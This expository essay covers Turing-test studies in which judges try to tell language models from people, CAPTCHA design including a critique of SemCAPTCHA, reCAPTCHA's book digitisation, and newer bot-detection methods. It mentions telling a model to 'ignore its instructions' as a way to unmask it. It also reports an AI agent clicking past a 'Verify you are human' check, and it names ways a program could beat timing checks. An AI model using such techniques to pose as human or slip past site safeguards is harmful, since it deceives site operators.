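Jones and Bergen had each judge exchange messages with a person and a language model at the same time, on a split screen, and choose the human after five minutes. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, the judges knew that one of the two was an AI, as judges did in the Loebner contest. This made the task harder for the models than a test in which judges don't suspect that a machine is present.

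Jones and Bergen recruited 126 students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed 1,023 games. In some games the model received only brief instructions and background information. In others it also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Another 205 people played a 15-minute version. The table shows how often the judges chose the machine as the human. A rate of 50 percent would mean that they could not tell the difference.

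| Machine | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

A model could reach 50 percent if the judges were just guessing, but they usually identified ELIZA as the machine, so they were paying attention. Jones and Bergen also argue that knowing there is one person and one machine helps the judge. This makes a pass more impressive, though Łupkowski and Rybacka saw that knowledge as a drawback.

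A score of 73 percent is odd in a test of imitation because it means the judges could distinguish the model from the person but usually mistook one for the other. Jones and Bergen explain that the test measures how well a respondent fits the judge's idea of a human. The real people were not told to play a character, and might have done better if they had been. Judges who knew more about language models or often used chatbots were not consistently more accurate. The most accurate judges typed something strange or told the model to ignore its instructions, but few tried this.

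Segersven and Henttonen expected a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, to do worse in Finnish, which is much rarer in training data than English. They had the model write its own instructions for posing as a person. Of the 36 judges, who could ask anything and had no time limit, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided. This is weaker evidence than the American results, because the study had no simple program like ELIZA for comparison and too few judges to reliably detect a modest difference.

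The judges' reasons are more informative. In 23 cases, judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided in the rest. Łupkowski's formal account of the judge starts from beliefs about what humans are like, but these judges made mistakes because of a false belief about machines.

Speech has been harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), an experiment with spoken dialogue, listeners judged real speakers to be human 87 percent of the time in English and 70 percent in Chinese. No machine, including GPT-4o, got above 38 percent in either language. Newer systems may do better.

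## CAPTCHA tested and in use, and its link to human computation

A website cannot pay a person to question every visitor, so it uses a program to decide which visitors are human. Łupkowski illustrates the need for such a program with a 1999 poll in which the site Slashdot asked which university trained the best computer scientists. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university repeatedly, and students at MIT wrote their own the next day. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other university reached 1,000. Spammers use similar programs to register free e-mail accounts in bulk.

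### What a CAPTCHA has to do

Łupkowski takes five requirements for a CAPTCHA from the work of Moni Naor and Henry Baird:

1. The system generates new tasks automatically.
2. A human user can solve a task quickly.
3. Only people pass, and they need no specialist knowledge.
4. Bots, or automated programs, cannot pass.
5. The test does not go out of date as technology and programming methods change, even though its algorithm is public.

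The third and fourth overlap almost completely. None of the five requires that nearly all people pass, though Łupkowski clearly wants this too, since he thinks ease of use determines whether a CAPTCHA is attractive.

The claim that programs cannot pass a CAPTCHA also needs a limit on their success rate, because a program can try thousands of times. In *reCAPTCHA* (2008), von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues count a CAPTCHA as broken if a program succeeds even 5 percent of the time, and give 1 in 10,000 as the usual limit.

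Łupkowski admits in a footnote that the fifth requirement is somewhat idealised, because a CAPTCHA relies on a problem that AI researchers cannot solve yet but may solve later. By 2010 programs could already read a good deal of distorted text. Yahoo briefly used a CAPTCHA called Gimpy, in which users had to identify three of seven distorted words, but they found it too hard. In its replacement, EZ-Gimpy, they had to identify only one word. Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik then wrote a program that passed Gimpy 33 percent of the time and EZ-Gimpy 92 percent of the time. Another program solved 60 percent of Microsoft's tasks.

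Stronger distortion also makes text harder for people to read. The best of three text-recognition programs tested on PessimalPrint read 0.29 percent of 685 words, but its designers did not check whether people could read them. BaffleText used invented words such as "emperly", so that programs could not rely on a dictionary. The 33 people who tried it got 79 percent of the tasks right.

### SemCAPTCHA

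In *SemCAPTCHA* (2008), Łupkowski and his colleague Mariusz Urbański proposed a task that required understanding as well as reading. The user sees a distorted picture of three animal names and clicks on the odd one out. In their Polish example, the names are *kaczka* (duck), *kukułka* (cuckoo) and *krowa* (cow), and the answer is the cow, the only mammal. The words look similar in length, so their appearance does not reveal the answer.

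Just before the picture, a word connected with the answer, such as "milk", flashes on the screen for about 70 milliseconds. Psychologists call such a word a prime, because people recognise a word faster if they have just seen a related one. The system also measures how long the user takes to click after the picture appears, and compares this with a standard time for people. It uses both the answer and the speed to decide whether the user is human.

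Łupkowski and Urbański tested the idea on 64 students, each of whom did ten tasks after a training task. Primes lasting 60 to 100 milliseconds preceded the tasks for 31 students, and the other 33 saw no primes. The primed students took 2.3 seconds on average and the others 3.4. The difference was significant on the last eight tasks, and Łupkowski and Urbański suggest that the students needed practice on the first two. The primed students were not more accurate. They got 83 percent of the answers right, compared with 85 percent for the others.

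The two tasks with the longest primes (90 and 100 milliseconds) also had the largest time savings, about two seconds each. Perhaps the students had time to read these primes and use them as hints, but two tasks are too few to tell.

Accuracy is a bigger problem than the paper suggests. About one answer in six was wrong, and only 33 of the 64 students got the first task right. This was partly because of its picture, which they rated among the hardest. But a website visitor normally sees only one task and has no training, so the first task may be the most realistic of the ten.

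Łupkowski and Urbański argue that SemCAPTCHA is easy by comparing it with ARTiFACIAL, in which the user finds a face in a confusing picture and clicks on six points on it. People took 14 seconds on average to do this. Time is a reasonable guide to difficulty within SemCAPTCHA, where slower tasks also felt harder, but it is a poor way to compare SemCAPTCHA's one click with ARTiFACIAL's six. According to the 2010 book, people failed to find the face in only one of 340 ARTiFACIAL tasks, so ARTiFACIAL looks slower but much more reliable than SemCAPTCHA.

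Łupkowski and Urbański also ran three text-recognition programs on SemCAPTCHA and on the CAPTCHAs of three large websites. The table shows the share of characters each program read correctly.

| CAPTCHA | GOCR | Asprise OCR | ABBYY FineReader |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemCAPTCHA | 4.1% | 6.2% | 13.0% |
| Yahoo! | 2.8% | 1.4% | 19.7% |
| wp.pl | 52.9% | 16.7% | 5.0% |
| gazeta.pl | 45.0% | 0% | 47.1% |

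They conclude that SemCAPTCHA is at least as hard for machines as the CAPTCHAs then in use. The figures roughly support this for general-purpose software, but they do not show how SemCAPTCHA would fare against a program written specially for it, the kind that had beaten Gimpy.

Only 34.4 percent of the students said they would solve a SemCAPTCHA whenever they registered for an e-mail account, compared with all 18 people who answered the same question about BaffleText. Łupkowski and Urbański call their survey results "very promising" and suggest that students may care less about web security than the BaffleText group, who worked at a research centre. That may be true, but e-mail registration is the paper's own main example of a case where a site needs a CAPTCHA that will not drive users away.

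### Guessing the odd one out

SemCAPTCHA was only a design when the paper came out. It has a serious flaw, because a program that clicks on one of the three words at random is right a third of the time. Łupkowski and Urbański themselves quote Mori and Malik's remark that a 33 percent success rate made Gimpy useless for screening out bots.

The site could ask for several correct answers in a row. It would need nine to bring a guessing program's chance of passing below 1 in 10,000, since 3⁹ is 19,683. If people get each task right 84 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, only about 21 percent of them would pass all nine.

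The timing check does little to help. It would catch a program that clicked instantly or took much longer than a person, but a program can wait two seconds before it clicks. Łupkowski's reading of the Turing test allows a machine to delay its replies so that its speed doesn't give it away. The experiment also could not show that timing separates people from programs, because it compared people only with other people.

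The suggested limits are also doubtful. Łupkowski and Urbański write that people take between 1.2 and 5.5 seconds, but add that more research could help to verify this. These numbers match the lowest and highest task averages in the primed group, so some individual students almost certainly fell outside that range. The unprimed group's average on the first task, 5.9 seconds, was also above the upper limit.

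A better version might use related primes on some tasks and unrelated ones on others, and check whether the visitor answers faster after related primes, as people do. But it would need many tasks per visitor, and a programmer who knew about the check could imitate the pattern.

Requiring users to understand the words also adds less protection than it seems to. The system sorts 500 animal names, fewer than Gimpy's 850 words, into categories such as mammals and birds. If the data are public, as a CAPTCHA's should be, a program that has read the three names can look up their categories. In his book, Łupkowski dismisses CAPTCHAs that ask for simple sums because adding the numbers is trivial once a program has read them, and the same objection applies to knowing that a cow is a mammal. The prime may even weaken the test, since "milk" is a clue for programs as well as people.

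### Does breaking a CAPTCHA solve an AI problem?

Łupkowski argues that CAPTCHAs are worth building even if people keep breaking them. If a CAPTCHA is well designed, by which he means that it precisely captures an open problem in AI, either nobody breaks it and it can serve as an automated Turing test, or somebody breaks it and thereby solves the problem. He also quotes Luis von Ahn and other CAPTCHA designers, who hoped that stating AI problems as carefully as cryptographers state their assumptions would speed up research.

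This is partly true. Mori and Malik's program came out of work on recognising objects against a cluttered background, which is useful well beyond websites. But Łupkowski also cites several attacks that used very simple image analysis, including his own from 2009. Someone who beats a CAPTCHA this way has found a weakness in one scheme and may have learned little about reading in general.

He could reply that a CAPTCHA with such a weakness was not well designed. This would preserve the argument but make it much less useful, because a website's owner may not find out whether a CAPTCHA is well designed until somebody breaks it.

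Even a well-designed CAPTCHA can be broken without solving the problem behind it, because breaking it takes much less. By von Ahn and colleagues' standard, a program that passes 5 percent of the time has broken the test, but a program that misreads 19 words out of 20 has not solved the problem of reading. Mori and Malik's program, which passed Gimpy 33 percent of the time, also broke the test without solving the problem. Spammers can also pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, in which case the test correctly identifies a human, but the spam still arrives and AI gains nothing.

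### Using the gap as labour

If programs cannot read a faded word, a website can use that word to keep them out, and a library digitising old books can ask people to read it. The library's use is an example of human computation, in which people do small tasks that programs cannot yet do and a computer combines the results.

People need a reason to take part, and the ESP Game gave them one by making the task fun. It showed the same picture to two strangers who could not communicate, and they scored when both typed the same word. The easiest way to match a stranger is to describe what is in the picture, so the matching words made good labels. By July 2008, about 200,000 players had contributed more than 50 million labels. Games that produce useful data as a by-product of play are called games with a purpose.

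ESP-PIX is a CAPTCHA based on labelled pictures. It shows four pictures of the same kind of object and asks the user to choose from a list what the pictures have in common. Łupkowski considers this type of CAPTCHA very user-friendly, but points out that a program could look up the answer in its collection of labelled pictures. Randomly distorting the pictures gives some protection against this.

Von Ahn and colleagues designed reCAPTCHA to block bots and get useful work from the people who solve it. They estimated that people typed more than 100 million CAPTCHAs a day, and wanted to use that effort to digitise old books and newspapers. In reCAPTCHA, two text-recognition programs read each scanned page. If the programs disagree about a word, or the word is not in the dictionary, reCAPTCHA shows it to a user next to a control word with a known answer. A user who types the control word correctly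 counts as human, and the system records their other answer as a guess at the unknown word.

Each person's guess counts as one vote and each program's as half a vote, and a spelling needs at least 2.5 votes to win. Two people who agree with each other and with one of the programs are enough, and such agreement settled about 68 percent of the words. If the first three people agree with each other but with neither program, the word becomes a control word for later users. The judge's stock of answers grows as it judges, whereas McKinstry had to collect his answers for MIST beforehand.

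Von Ahn and colleagues tested reCAPTCHA on 50 articles from the *New York Times* archive, the oldest from 1860. Of 24,080 words, reCAPTCHA got 99.1 percent right and a standard text-recognition program 83.5 percent. The professional transcripts used as the answer key originally contained 189 errors, nearly as many as reCAPTCHA's 216. In reCAPTCHA's first year, users deciphered more than 440 million words, equivalent to about 17,600 books.

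It was also a fairly good CAPTCHA. People passed 96.1 percent of the time and took about 13 seconds, no longer than an ordinary CAPTCHA takes. Visitors from English-speaking countries passed slightly more often than others, so a few people failed partly because of their language.

Łupkowski's either/or argument works better for reCAPTCHA than for most of its rivals, because we can calculate how much a successful attack would improve text recognition. Control words, which both programs had failed to read, make up about 4 percent of the words in the scanned books. If a new program can pass a fraction *p* of the tests without access to the stored answers, it can improve text recognition on those books by 0.04*p*. A program that passed every time would add 4 percentage points, while one that passed 5 percent of the time would still break the CAPTCHA but add only 0.2 percentage points.

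The two uses also work against each other in the long run. Every word that people decipher could be used to train a text-recognition program, and a better program would leave fewer words that bots can't read.

### Łupkowski's own games

Łupkowski later designed games of this kind himself. He and Patrycja Wietrzycka wrote about one of them, QuestGen, in the journal *Homo Ludens* in 2015, and he and Dagmara Dziedzic wrote about games with a purpose in science in the same journal in 2016. Łupkowski, Ginzburg and colleagues (2024), in *QRGS*, reuse a diagram from the 2016 article that places "scientific discovery games" where crowdsourcing, human computation and the use of game elements overlap. Their main example is Galaxy Zoo, in which volunteers sorted photographs of nearly a million galaxies by shape because programs did it badly and there were too few experts.

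In QuestGen, two randomly paired players solve a detective puzzle within a time limit. One plays the Detective and asks questions, while the other plays the Informer and answers them. They swap roles between puzzles. Each puzzle has one correct solution and one recommended path of questions to it. Łupkowski and Ignaszak (2017), in *Inferential Erotetic Logic in Modelling of Cooperative Problem Solving Involving Questions*, used the game to compare how people reason with questions against these recommended paths.

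The paths come from the same logic of questions that Łupkowski used to describe a judge's strategy in the Turing test, so the results are also relevant to that account. Łupkowski and colleagues report 116 games by 40 players. The Detective found the correct solution in 91 of them but followed the recommended path exactly in only 44. The Detective gave a wrong answer in another 18 games and no answer in 7. People can evidently question well without following the recommended path exactly. However, a detective puzzle is easier than a Turing test, because the Informer is there to help and the Detective does not have to consider what humans are like.

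No program can replace QuestGen's players, because Łupkowski wants to study the players themselves. The ESP Game used people to label pictures because programs could not yet do it, so a good enough program could replace its players.

The same is true of QRGS, in which people play a character and answer questions in character. In one story the user is a station's head of security and has to put off a journalist politely. Łupkowski and colleagues wanted more examples of evasive and indirect answers, because some types are rare in recorded conversations. Their 2018 pilot study collected 100 answers from 25 people in five days, without supervision or any record of who the participants were. A language model could now write convincing answers, so anyone who collects them this way needs a way to check that people wrote them.

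### What websites use now

Distorted text is no longer much of an obstacle, because general-purpose AI models can read it. They can also identify what a photograph shows, which undermines the picture puzzles that largely replaced distorted text. In July 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which uses a web browser on a person's behalf, ticked a "Verify you are human" box and continued its task. AI agents still failed many puzzles that year that involved dragging pieces or making a series of precise clicks, but models have since become much better at operating computers.

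Many sites now rely less on puzzles and more on how a visitor behaves. Google's reCAPTCHA version 3 scores each visit without setting a task. Cloudflare's Turnstile runs checks in the background of the browser and usually shows the visitor at most a checkbox. SemCAPTCHA's timing check was a simple early example of this approach.

These systems are not open in the way Łupkowski asked for. Their operators keep many of the signals secret because anyone who knew them could imitate them. His either/or argument also does not apply, since learning to imitate an ordinary visitor's browser does not solve an open problem in AI.

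Device attestation relies on hardware instead. The maker of a phone or computer uses a cryptographic token to vouch that a request comes from a genuine device, as Apple does with its Private Access Tokens. This makes it expensive to run thousands of fake visitors, but an AI agent working on its owner's laptop may pass as easily as the owner.

Proof of personhood tries to establish that a distinct human being is behind each account. The company behind World, formerly Worldcoin, scans people's irises and gives each person a single digital credential, which they can use without revealing their name. Such a credential would have limited the Carnegie Mellon students to one vote each in the Slashdot poll, but it would not have shown whether a student or a student's program cast the vote. Unlike a distorted-word CAPTCHA, it also requires people to trust whoever issues the credentials.
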